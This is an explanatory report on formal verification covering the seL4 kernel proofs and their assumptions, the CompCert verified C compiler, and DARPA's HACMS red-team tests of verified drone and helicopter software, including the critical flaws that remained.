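A developer first writes a policy that sorts threads and objects into groups and lists the rights each group has over the others. Integrity means that a kernel call changes only what the policy lets the calling thread change. A second theorem shows that an untrusted thread can never acquire rights beyond the policy, so integrity still holds for later calls. Both theorems relate the state before a step to the state after it, so by refinement they hold for the C code as well as the abstract specification, without further proof. The work took months, compared with years for the proof of functional correctness.

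Confidentiality is harder to prove because a single run does not show whether secret data has reached a program. If a number in the program's memory changes from 3 to 7, the 7 may or may not depend on someone else's data. The definition therefore compares two runs and checks what a partition P, a group of programs that the policy isolates from others, can observe in each. The runs start from two states that are identical in everything P may observe but differ elsewhere. If the partition now running may send information to P, the two states must also agree on what that partition can observe. Confidentiality requires that after one step from each state, the resulting states still look identical to P.

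Klein and colleagues use a tiny program to show how code can refine its specification and still fail this test. Suppose that P can read the variable v1, that another partition keeps a secret in v2, and that the specification lets v1 become either 0 or 1. The following code meets that specification:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

A run that starts with v2 = 0 ends with v1 = 1, and a run that starts with v2 = 1 ends with v1 = 0. The specification allows both results, but P can read the secret from v1.

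seL4's abstract scheduler left exactly this kind of choice open, and the real scheduler's choice of the next partition could depend on what threads in other partitions were doing. The team replaced it with one that gives partitions turns in a fixed rotation and uses priorities only within a partition. They also wrote a second version of the abstract specification, in which every choice that a program could observe had a single outcome, and repaired the refinement proof to match. They finished the confidentiality proof in November 2012.

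The work exposed ways of passing information that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. The team excluded most of these by setting conditions on how a developer sets up the system, rather than treating them as bugs. For example, all interrupts except the timer's must be off, so drivers have to keep checking their devices. Also, no partition may delete an object it shares with another. A system that breaks these conditions still has a functionally correct kernel, but the confidentiality theorem does not apply to it.

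Developers could easily make mistakes in such a setup because the policy has to match thousands of individual capabilities. The team designed a program that reads a description of the intended capabilities and creates them when the system starts. They proved that the design either produces the described setup or halts, but in 2014 they had not yet proved that the program's C code followed the design.

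### From C to machine code

The 2009 theorem was about seL4's C code, so a compiler bug could still have produced a faulty kernel. The obvious remedy was to use the verified compiler CompCert, but the kernel crashed when the team first compiled it that way. The fault was in the scripts that combine the compiled pieces into one program, which relied on behavior of GCC, the usual compiler, that the C standard does not guarantee. A subtler problem was that CompCert's theorem covers only programs that follow the rules of standard C, and seL4 deliberately breaks some of them, for instance by turning whole numbers into memory addresses.

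The team kept GCC and checked its output. Their tool uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to determine what each function in the machine code does. Automatic provers then try to show that the function refines the corresponding C. The resulting theorem does not depend on the compiler being correct, but it does depend on this tool and on the provers, which lack Isabelle's small trusted core.

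At GCC's first level of optimisation, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At the level developers normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The team found no genuine compiler bugs in the process. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced the same result for RISC-V, an openly published processor design, and called it the first for any 64-bit architecture.

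### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what can still go wrong:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory must work as the model describes.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct control of the hardware. Developers have reviewed them but not proved them correct.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly, including its store of recent address translations.
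- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel to its starting state, and the proof begins after they finish.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** The team proved the conditions that it believed were sufficient for the kernel to read and write its own memory reliably, but Isabelle did not force the list of conditions to be complete.
- **Devices with direct memory access.** A network card that writes straight to memory could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs separate verification.
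- **Timing.** The confidentiality theorem does not cover information that leaks through how long things take.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every area the proof does not cover, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

Some known attacks use timing. Suppose a program with access to a secret runs just before a spy program on the same processor. The first program changes what is left in the cache by using some parts of its own memory and not others, and this affects how long the spy's memory accesses take. Neither program has read the other's memory, so the confidentiality theorem still holds while the secret leaks. The remedy is to give each program its own part of the cache where possible, clear everything else whenever the kernel switches programs, and start the next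 program only at a fixed time. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and ARM processors that earlier researchers examined lacked some of the necessary instructions. An experimental RISC-V processor now has them, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks on hardware of that kind.

There is also a specification gap. Programmers who use seL4 rely on its reference manual, which describes in English what each call does, but nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification guarantees this behaviour. Sison gives the example of a call that waits for a signal. The existing proofs treat each entry into the kernel as a separate step, but for the waiting program this is a single call, which may return only after many other programs have entered the kernel. In July 2026 the proofs for the first few cases were almost complete.

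### Proof status in 2026

Each theorem applies only to particular settings of the kernel on particular processors. Proofcraft, a company that Klein's colleague June Andronick heads and where Klein is chief scientist, now does much of the work of extending the proofs. The table combines the project's list, seL4's *Verified Configurations*, with the later announcements in Proofcraft (2026):

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
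|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit ARM | Proved | Proved | Proved in August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved | Announced in 2021, but not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the fast message path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit RISC-V | Proved in June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

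The 32-bit ARM row describes one development board. Three other 32-bit ARM versions have only a functional-correctness proof, and a fourth, the mixed-criticality version, has an unfinished one.

The mixed-criticality version is for machines such as cars, where vital software shares a processor with less important software and must always get the processor time it needs. It required changes throughout the kernel, and the proof took years. Proofcraft plans to extend the proof to 64-bit ARM.

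Another change in June 2026 relaxed a condition of the confidentiality proof. Developers previously had to build a single, fixed timetable for the partitions into the kernel. They can now load several timetables and switch between them, for example to allow longer turns while the system starts up.

The restriction to one core has lasted longest. A version of seL4 in which several cores share one kernel remains unverified, and developers have found defects in it. Proofcraft is working to verify a simpler design, the static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 and applications can still use several cores. In April 2026 Klein reported progress on extending the proofs to this design.

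## The proof of the CompCert C compiler

The seL4 team proved its kernel correct in C and then had to check GCC's output function by function, because a compiler can introduce errors. Such errors are not rare; the CompCert manual cites a 1995 test that found faulty integer division in 12 of 20 commercial compilers. They hardly matter for ordinary software, because most programs have far more bugs of their own. But if the compiler makes an error, a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled code that the processor runs.

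Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that in 2009 some makers of safety-critical software guarded against compiler errors by turning off all optimisations and reading the generated assembly code, a readable form of machine code, by hand. This took time, made the programs slower and could still miss errors. Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, a French public research institute, instead wrote CompCert, which compiles C to assembly code, and proved it correct. They wrote the proof and most of the compiler in Coq.

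### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert's main theorem is about a program's observable behaviour, which consists of its input and output operations, in order, and whether it finishes normally, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something the C standard leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Running time and memory use don't count as observable behaviour.

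Write S ⇓ B if program S can run with behaviour B, and call S safe if it can never go wrong. The theorem, known as semantic preservation, holds for every source program S and compiled program C:

if compile(S) = C and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

The CompCert proof is a refinement proof, with the source program as the abstract description. The compiled program does only what the source allows, so it cannot go wrong if the source program cannot.

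Requiring the source and compiled programs to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023) gives the example of the expression `f() + g()`, where f adds 1 to a shared variable and returns the result, and g subtracts 1 and returns the result. If the variable starts at 0, calling f first gives 1 + 0 = 1, while calling g first gives −1 + 0 = −1. C permits either order, so the source program has two possible behaviours. The compiled program has only one, because the compiler has to pick an order.

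The theorem applies only if S is safe. Klein's one-line division program goes wrong when the divisor is zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiled version will then stop or report an error. If nothing uses the result, CompCert may delete the division. The programmer still has to make sure, by proof or otherwise, that the source never divides by zero.

If every behaviour of the source program S meets some specification, every behaviour of the compiled code C meets it too, because C's behaviours are all behaviours of S. A weaker definition of correctness would require the compiler to preserve only the specification. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, points out that if the specification were "print a prime number", such a compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. The drawback is that changing the application's specification might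 then require a new proof about the compiler.

Secrecy is an exception, as it was for seL4. Cryptographic programmers avoid branching on secret data because the choice of branch can affect the running time. A compiler could introduce such a branch without changing any observable behaviour. In 2020, Blazy and six colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for a modified CompCert. It states that if secrets don't affect the source program's branches or the addresses it uses, they don't affect those of the compiled code either.

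The theorem also allows the compiler to reject a program. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so people have to test whether CompCert is useful.

### A toy compiler for arithmetic

The first published compiler proof, from 1967, was for arithmetic expressions. Researchers checked a version of it with Stanford LCF in 1972, and it is now a student exercise. Blazy's version includes variables, but expressions with only numbers are enough to show the idea.

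The target is a machine with a stack of numbers. `Push n` puts n on top of the stack. `Add` removes the top two numbers and puts back their sum, and `Multiply` does the same with their product. The compiler has three rules:

- compile(n) = Push n
- compile(a + b) = compile(a), then compile(b), then Add
- compile(a × b) = compile(a), then compile(b), then Multiply

For 2 + 3 × 4 these rules give five instructions:

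| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| Push 2 | 2 |
| Push 3 | 3, 2 |
| Push 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Multiply | 12, 2 |
| Add | 14 |

The theorem is that, for every expression e, running compile(e) from an empty stack leaves exactly one number on the stack, the value of e.

The natural way to prove it is by induction: assume that the theorem holds for the smaller expressions a and b, and derive it for a + b. But this attempt fails. In the example, the code for 3 × 4 starts with a 2 already on the stack, and the theorem covers only empty stacks. The proof needs a more general statement:

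Running compile(e) on any stack t leaves the value of e on top of t.

Now the induction works. If e is a number, the statement is immediate. For a + b, the code for a pushes the value of a onto the stack t. The code for b then starts from this longer stack, which the general statement allows, and pushes the value of b. `Add` replaces the two values with their sum, which is the value of a + b. Multiplication works the same way. Taking t to be empty gives the original theorem.

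Suppose the language also has subtraction, and the programmer reverses the operands, so that `Subtract` computes b − a instead of a − b. The test on 2 + 3 × 4 still passes, and so does a test on 5 − 5. The proof cannot be completed, because it would require a − b to equal b − a for all a and b.

### The chain from C to assembly

C has loops, pointers and function calls, and it is a long way from assembly language, so CompCert makes the translation in small steps. The commented source code of CompCert (2025) lists 20 of these steps, or passes. Some rewrite a program within one language to make it faster or simpler. Others translate it into the next language in this chain:

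| Language | Main change on the way into it |
|---|---|
| CompCert C | Starting point of the proved translation |
| Clight | Side effects move out of expressions, which fixes the order of evaluation |
| C#minor | Operations no longer depend on types, so adding integers and adding fractions become different operations |
| Cminor | Local variables whose addresses the program uses get a place in memory |
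| CminorSel | Operations become ones that the processor offers |
| RTL | Each function becomes a graph of simple instructions on an unlimited supply of temporary variables |
| LTL | Each temporary variable gets a processor register or a place in memory |
| Linear | The graph becomes a list of instructions with jumps |
| Mach | Each function's block of memory gets an exact layout |
| Asm | Instructions become those of the processor |

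Most of the optimisations rewrite RTL programs. One replaces calculations with their results when those are already known, and another removes repeated or unneeded work.

Leroy called CompCert unremarkable as a compiler, built from textbook methods of the early 1990s. It was unusual because every language in the chain had a mathematical definition and every pass had a proof. Even passes that textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to verify. Of the 42,000 lines of Coq in 2009, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof.

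Each proof is a simulation, as in seL4, but mostly in the opposite direction. The seL4 team showed that the specification could match every step of the C code. For most CompCert passes, the proof shows that the compiled program can match every step of the source, sometimes using several steps to match one. On a stack machine, for example, x = x + 1 becomes four instructions: load x, push 1, add, and store the result in x.

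This direction is easier to prove, but on its own it doesn't show that the compiled program has no other behaviours. That follows because assembly language is deterministic. A program in it has only one behaviour for given inputs, so if the simulation shows that this is a behaviour of the source, the compiled program has no others. The argument doesn't work at the start of the chain, where CompCert fixes the order of evaluation and the source may have several behaviours that the compiled program lacks. There the proof has to run in the same direction as seL4's.

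Some source steps correspond to no compiled steps, so matching steps alone doesn't guarantee that the compiled program runs forever whenever the source does. For example, if a faulty compiler deleted the endless loop `while (1) {}`, each turn of the loop would match zero compiled steps and the matching would never fail, even though the compiled program ends. To rule this out, the proof assigns each source state a non-negative whole number and requires it to fall whenever a source step has no compiled counterpart. Such a number can't fall forever, so an endless source run forces the compiled program to keep taking steps.

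Combining the proofs of the individual passes is the easy part. Suppose one pass turns S into I and the next turns I into C. If S is safe, every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S, so I is also safe. The theorem for the second pass then applies, so every behaviour of C is a behaviour of I and hence of S. If either pass reports an error, so does the whole compilation. Repeating this argument along the chain gives the theorem for the complete translation.

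### Checking each translation instead of the translator

Translation validation is another way to get the same guarantee without proving the compiler correct. After each run, a second program, the validator, compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the result only if it can establish that they match. The seL4 team checks GCC's output this way.

If someone proves the validator correct, the guarantee is as strong as for a proved compiler. The validator can check the output of any compiler, with an error reported unless it accepts. Any code returned has passed the validator, so by the validator's theorem it preserves the behaviour of the source. LCF similarly divides the work between tactics and the proof checker.

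CompCert uses a proved checker for register allocation, the pass from RTL to LTL. A processor has only a few registers, perhaps 16 or 32, and they are much faster than memory. Two temporary variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time. Finding a good assignment of variables to registers takes complicated methods, but checking one is easy. In 2009 CompCert used unproved code to choose the assignment, and the checker made sure that no two variables needed at the same time shared a register. The rest of the pass had an ordinary proof.

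When there are too few registers, the compiler has to move some values out to memory and back. CompCert's proved method for this was crude, which was acceptable on the PowerPC, with its many registers, but not on x86 processors, which then had few. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, considered proving the better methods daunting, so they designed a validator for the whole pass. CompCert adopted a new allocator based on this approach in version 2.0, in June 2013.

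Their validator works backward through each function, keeping a list of equations that say which register or memory slot must hold which variable. Take two lines of source, in which x and y are parameters:

`z = x + y; w = z * x;`

Suppose the allocator keeps x in register R1 and y in R2, and puts z in R2, since y isn't used after the addition. Just before the multiplication, the equations z = R2 and x = R1 must hold. The addition makes z = R2 true if x = R1 and y = R2 held before it. It doesn't change R1, so x = R1 remains true. The validator then only has to check that x and y start out in those registers.

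Now suppose a bug makes the allocator put z in R1. The multiplication then requires both z = R1 and x = R1. But the addition has overwritten R1 with the sum while leaving x unchanged, so x = R1 may no longer hold, and the validator rejects the translation. With x = 5 and y = 2, the faulty code would have computed 7 × 7 = 49 instead of 7 × 5 = 35.

With validation, a bug in the allocator stops the compilation, and so does a correct translation that is too subtle for the validator. A direct proof avoids this but takes more work. Blazy and two colleagues proved an allocation algorithm correct in Coq, and their proof is 4,800 lines long, according to a post by Gallium, the Inria team that developed CompCert. A validator also lets developers replace the allocator without redoing any proof.

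The same approach can add optimisations that CompCert lacks. The official version leaves instructions roughly in source order, which is often not the fastest. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a variant in which unproved code reorders the instructions and a proved checker confirms that the result is equivalent.

### What lies outside the proof

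The manual estimates that the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation. The remaining parts are mostly at the two ends, where CompCert reads C text and where it writes assembly text:

| Stage | Status |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing, which inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | Unproved external program |
| Parsing, which turns text into a tree | Proved since version 2.3 (2014), apart from a preliminary step |
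| Elaboration, which simplifies the tree and adds types | Unproved |
| Type checking of the resulting CompCert C program | Proved since version 2.5 (2015) |
| Translation from CompCert C to Asm | Proved |
| Expansion of some Asm instructions, and printing as text | Unproved |
| Assembling and linking, which produce the final program | Unproved external programs |

It was unclear what a proof of the parser should show. Leroy asked in 2009 what a program's text could mean, if not what the tree that a parser builds from it means. *Validating LR(1) Parsers* (Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy, 2012) used the grammar of C as the specification. A tool generates the parser from the grammar, and a validator, proved correct in Coq, checks that the parser agrees with the grammar. The preliminary step that resolves ambiguities in C text remains unproved. For example, `a * b;` is a multiplication if `a` is a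 variable, but it declares `b` as a pointer if `a` is the name of a type.

Near the end of compilation, some gaps in the proof come from the way CompCert models memory. The model treats every variable and every function's working memory as a separate block. A real processor has one long row of addresses, and a function gets its working memory by subtracting a number from a register. The model cannot express that these are equivalent, so unproved code makes the conversion. For the last two steps, assembling and linking, AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* describes a tool called Valex, which compares CompCert's instructions with those in the finished program.

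Coq translates CompCert into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into a working program. Both translations belong to the trusted base, along with Coq's proof checker. However, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, knew of no bug in Coq's translation that could make CompCert produce wrong code. They found that the known problems in CompCert were all outside its proved parts, mostly in the expansion and printing of assembly instructions. They therefore thought that testing this code more systematically would improve reliability more than the work on Coq's translation that attracts academics.

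Leroy considered the definitions of C and assembly language perhaps the most delicate part of the trusted base. If CompCert's definition of C differs from what programmers expect, the proof is about a slightly different language. For example, `malloc`, the standard function for requesting memory, always succeeds in CompCert's model, but a real computer can run out of memory. In theory, a proved optimisation could delete a programmer's check for failure, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did. People can test the definition of C with an interpreter that comes with CompCert. It executes programs directly according to the definition and stops with an error if, for example, a program reads past the end of an array.

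The original theorem also covered only programs that CompCert compiled as a single file. In 2016, version 2.7 extended it to programs in several files, but the theorem still doesn't cover functions compiled by another compiler, and most real programs use libraries that contain such functions.

### Speed, releases and processors

In 2009 Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC processor. The code CompCert generated ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, but on average it was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12% slower at the second. The standard test programs used features of C that CompCert did not yet support, so Leroy assembled his own, and he admitted that there were too few for firm conclusions.

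Later measurements are similar. According to the project's overview, code compiled with CompCert runs about 10%, 15% and 20% slower than code compiled with GCC 4 at its first three levels of optimisation. The manual also gives a figure of about 10% against the first level of GCC 11, on a 64-bit ARM processor. CompCert does worse on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic, because it doesn't optimise loops.

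Developers of the software CompCert was meant for had often turned optimisation off, so GCC at full optimisation was often the wrong comparison. Blazy reports a 2012 trial on flight control software for the Airbus A380, where the previous compilation method kept no variables in registers between operations. CompCert reduced the estimated worst-case running time by an average of 13.5% per file.

The project made its first public release in March 2008. CompCert now accepts nearly all of the C language, though not arrays whose length is unknown until the program runs. Leroy's 2009 compiler produced code only for PowerPC, and the developers later added ARM, x86 and RISC-V, including 64-bit versions. Each processor architecture needs its own definition of assembly language and its own versions of the passes that depend on the architecture, but the developers can reuse the other passes and their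 proofs. As of July 2026, the latest version in the CompCert release history was 3.17, from February 2026.

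## The HACMS attack tests on a drone and a helicopter

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert each cover a single program under stated assumptions. An attacker can violate those assumptions or attack the unproved software around the program. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA ran from August 2012 to the spring of 2017, put verified software into whole vehicles and paid professionals to try to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) calls seL4 and CompCert crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the work, because they gave some confidence that it could succeed.

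A red team first attacked each vehicle with its original software. Researchers then rebuilt the software, and the red team attacked again at the end of each of three 18-month phases. The red team consisted of Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security, which made most of the break-in attempts. HACMS also covered ground vehicles, but the best-known tests were on two aircraft. The SMACCM project (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models) rebuilt the software for both. Its members were Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the NICTA group behind seL4.

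### The aircraft and the rules of the test

One aircraft was a hobbyist's quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone with open-source software. Every researcher in the programme could work on it. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Access to the helicopter was restricted, so the researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

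The red team played a remote attacker who knew everything about the target. It received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members also took part in design meetings. The team had six weeks for an assessment and could not touch the aircraft or tamper with its hardware. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

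The red team easily compromised both original aircraft. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. The attackers could then have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

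### How the rebuilt aircraft worked

Each rebuilt aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. Attackers could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer, so the team ran seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into isolated components.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe a simplified version of the quadcopter's design. A command from the ground took this route:

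1. The radio software received an encrypted message.
2. A cryptography component decrypted the message and checked that it came from the ground station.
3. If the check succeeded, the component passed the command to the driver for the network between the two computers.
4. The flight computer carried out the command.

The camera software ran on Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 treated as one more component. The team assumed this software had security holes. The virtual machine's only link to the rest of the mission computer was a channel to the cryptography component, for sending pictures to the ground. An attacker who took over Linux could send false pictures, but could not read the encryption keys, which were in another component's memory, or send commands directly to the flight computer. An attacker who took over the radio software could alter a message, but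 the altered message would fail the check in step 2. This argument holds only if seL4 enforces the boundaries and the cryptography is sound.

Galois designed a programming language, Ivory, for the new components. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the C features that cause most memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers always point to something, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on pointers. A companion language, Tower, describes a program's tasks and how they connect, and generates the C code that links them. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that Ivory alone does not give high assurance of functional correctness, so an Ivory program can still compute the wrong answer.

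The team also wrote a model of each aircraft's architecture, listing its components and the channels between them. Each component had a contract listing assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The team used a tool called AGREE to try to prove that the contracts together implied stated properties of the whole system.

The helicopter's communication protocol, for example, let several ground stations share control with different levels of authority, so that one station might steer the camera while another set the route. Suppose one component guarantees that it grants a station only the authority allowed by the mission plan, and another guarantees that it accepts a route only from a station with authority over the route. Then the helicopter never accepts a route from a station that the plan doesn't allow to set one. If the engineers left out the second guarantee, AGREE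 would produce a counterexample in which such a station sets the route.

AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts. Engineers have to establish this by other means, and Cofer and colleagues write that these may be model checking (an automatic search through a program's possible states) or just testing.

### Three rounds of rebuilding and attack

Boeing could not replace all of the helicopter's software at once, because the mission computer alone had 87,000 lines of C++. The engineers first moved all of it, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, since an attacker who broke in would still control everything in the virtual machine, but it let the engineers move functions out later, one at a time.

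| Phase | Main changes to the quadcopter | Main changes to the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the flight and communication software rewritten in Ivory | Existing mission software moved into a virtual machine on seL4 |
| 2 | A second computer added, running seL4, with the camera software confined in a virtual machine | Part of the mission software rewritten in Ivory, with new checks on who sent a command |
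| 3 | A geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area | A geofence, and part of the flight-control software rewritten in Ivory |

By the end of phase 1 the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of rebuilt code and nearly all of its original functions. Fisher and colleagues report that the team had proved that the software was free of memory errors, that it discarded any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any authentic, well-formed message that reached the aircraft eventually had its effect on the motors. After six weeks the red team had not broken in.

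The red team did find a replay attack on an early version of the new communication software. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. The repeated command can still look authentic and well-formed, so discarding messages that don't look that way does not stop the attack. People found the flaw while preparing a formal model of the software, and the red team's automatic tools could then find it too.

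Phase 2 made the test harder. The red team still attacked from outside, but it also received root access to the Linux virtual machine, which gave it full control there. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. In six weeks the red team could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt the rest of the aircraft. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

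In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, reports two test pilots aboard, while Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. Neither of the two attacks achieved its aim. One came from a compromised device in a USB socket and was meant to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. The other started in the camera software and was meant to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

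The six-week assessments are better evidence of security than this flight, because they let the red team look for its own attacks, while the flight tried only two. DARPA presents the flight as a sign of its confidence, since it was willing to risk the pilots' lives, but the risk was smaller than that suggests because a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and take over.

### What the team had proved

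The rebuilt aircraft combined software of very different quality:

| Part | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|
| seL4 | Proofs of correctness and isolation, for some versions |
| eChronos, the quadcopter's flight operating system | Some properties of the code proved by model checking |
| VxWorks, the helicopter's flight operating system | No proof; the mission computer shielded it from outside contact |
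| Components written in Ivory | The language prevents memory errors; most had no proof that they did the right thing |
| The helicopter's geofence | Proof of functional correctness |
| Architecture models | Stated properties proved of the model |
| Code that joined the components | Generated from the model by a tool that was mostly unverified |
| The helicopter's network software | Careful programming in C |
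| Linux and the camera software | None; seL4 confined them |

No theorem covered either aircraft as a whole. Klein and colleagues say that they had no formal proof of overall security, and that the security analysis was connected only informally to the proofs below it. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins went much further in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), claiming proofs that the systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

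The proof of isolation also had gaps. Klein and colleagues list a proof of functional correctness for the ARM version of seL4 with hardware support for virtual machines, but no proof of integrity or confidentiality. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine on an ARM processor, so the integrity and confidentiality theorems seem not to have covered the kernel that confined the red team. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which they list no proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the helicopter's kernel was unproved. In phase 3 the quadcopter's kernel also gained real-time extensions, apparently an early form of the mixed-criticality version that Proofcraft first proved correct in 2026.

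These kernels had much in common with the verified one, and no attacker broke out of them. But DARPA was wrong to describe the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, because the evidence for that came from testing, supported by a proof about closely related software.

### The flaws that remained

The red team's account is more critical than the sponsor's or the builders'. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) praises the final vehicles for resilience rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. But the vehicles still had vulnerabilities, which Draper sorts into three groups.

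Some problems came from the specification gap. The red team got one aircraft to violate its geofence, and made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the software relied on a poor model of how fast the vehicle could slow down. Such a crash can happen even if the software meets its specification. A vehicle travelling at speed v and slowing at a rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. If the specification assumes a rate of 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second should stop in 10 metres, so the software brakes when an obstacle is 10 metres away. If the real rate is 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 12.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

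Communications were a larger problem. Early in the programme, DARPA and the researchers left many aspects of communications security out of its scope. Draper Laboratory reports that for nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. The argument for the rebuilt design assumed sound cryptography. These flaws therefore matter even if every isolation boundary holds, because an attacker who can pass off a command as genuine does not need to break out of a virtual machine.

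The third group came from misuse of the tools. Non-experts could not always tell which uses of a tool the proofs covered, and could believe they had guarantees they lacked.

Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's praise but leave out these findings. They state that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with Draper's account, unless they excluded flaws outside the agreed scope.

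### How much the comparison can show

The HACMS tests compared each rebuilt aircraft with its original version. The original quadcopter used unencrypted communications, and the rebuild added encryption, checks on the sender, a safer programming language and isolation between components, as well as proofs. Engineers could have made most of these changes without proofs. DARPA had no control group to measure what the proofs contributed. That would have required a second team to rebuild the same aircraft along the same lines, using a well-tested but unproved kernel.

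The red team found flaws in specifications and communications, but none in memory safety or isolation, which the researchers' methods were meant to guarantee. This suggests that the methods worked where the researchers applied them. The result is weaker evidence for proofs in particular, because much of the memory safety came from the Ivory language, and other languages can prevent the same errors without anyone writing a proof about the program.

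Limited time is another weakness. If a team like this one would need a year on average to find a flaw, with the same chance each week, a six-week search would miss it about 89% of the time. Hostile governments can search for longer. Still, the original helicopter lasted less than an hour, so six weeks without a break-in is a very large improvement. The builders also had help that most developers lack, because the same red team told them what to fix after each round.

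The rules excluded several realistic threats. Nobody could guarantee that commands would arrive if an attacker jammed the radio, so the aircraft only had to follow a preset plan when it lost contact. The rules also left out attacks on the hardware, and the team saw no simple defence against someone who had stolen an authorized operator's identity. False sensor data needed a separate defence. Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes one against fake GPS signals, and the university's researchers demonstrated it on a ground robot and a car.

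Nearly all the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Fisher and her two co-authors managed the programme for DARPA, Klein and Cofer worked on the aircraft, and DARPA paid both the builders and the red team. The agency still uses HACMS to promote formal methods. Its brochure *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that if software is proved to do only what it should, nobody can hack it. The geofence and the crashing ground vehicle, both from HACMS, are counterexamples. Draper's report deserves more weight because the red team reported critical flaws despite having the same sponsor.

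### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021 Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited outsiders to try to attack it. According to the programme in Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the aircraft was working but unable to fly, and participants could connect by wifi to an isolated virtual machine on its mission computer. The area was open six hours a day for two days.

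DARPA's Ray Richards told Air Force Magazine that nobody took control of the quadcopter (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). An accompanying video showed attackers hijacking a drone that ran conventional software. They broke in through the camera, replaced the encryption keys and flew the drone to their own base.

The challenge adds little to the earlier tests. It lasted twelve hours rather than six weeks, and the result would mean more if we knew how many skilled people made a serious attempt. Anyone who knew of a way out of seL4 would also have had good reason not to reveal it at a public demonstration. Participants started inside the virtual machine, so they mainly tested the isolation that had already held against the red team, rather than the communications in which the red team had found critical flaws.

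## Faults found in verified software

The HACMS red team tried to take over whole vehicles. Other researchers have searched verified programs for errors of every kind and traced each one to the part of the system that caused it. Their results show how often errors turn up in code proved correct.

### Random testing of C compilers

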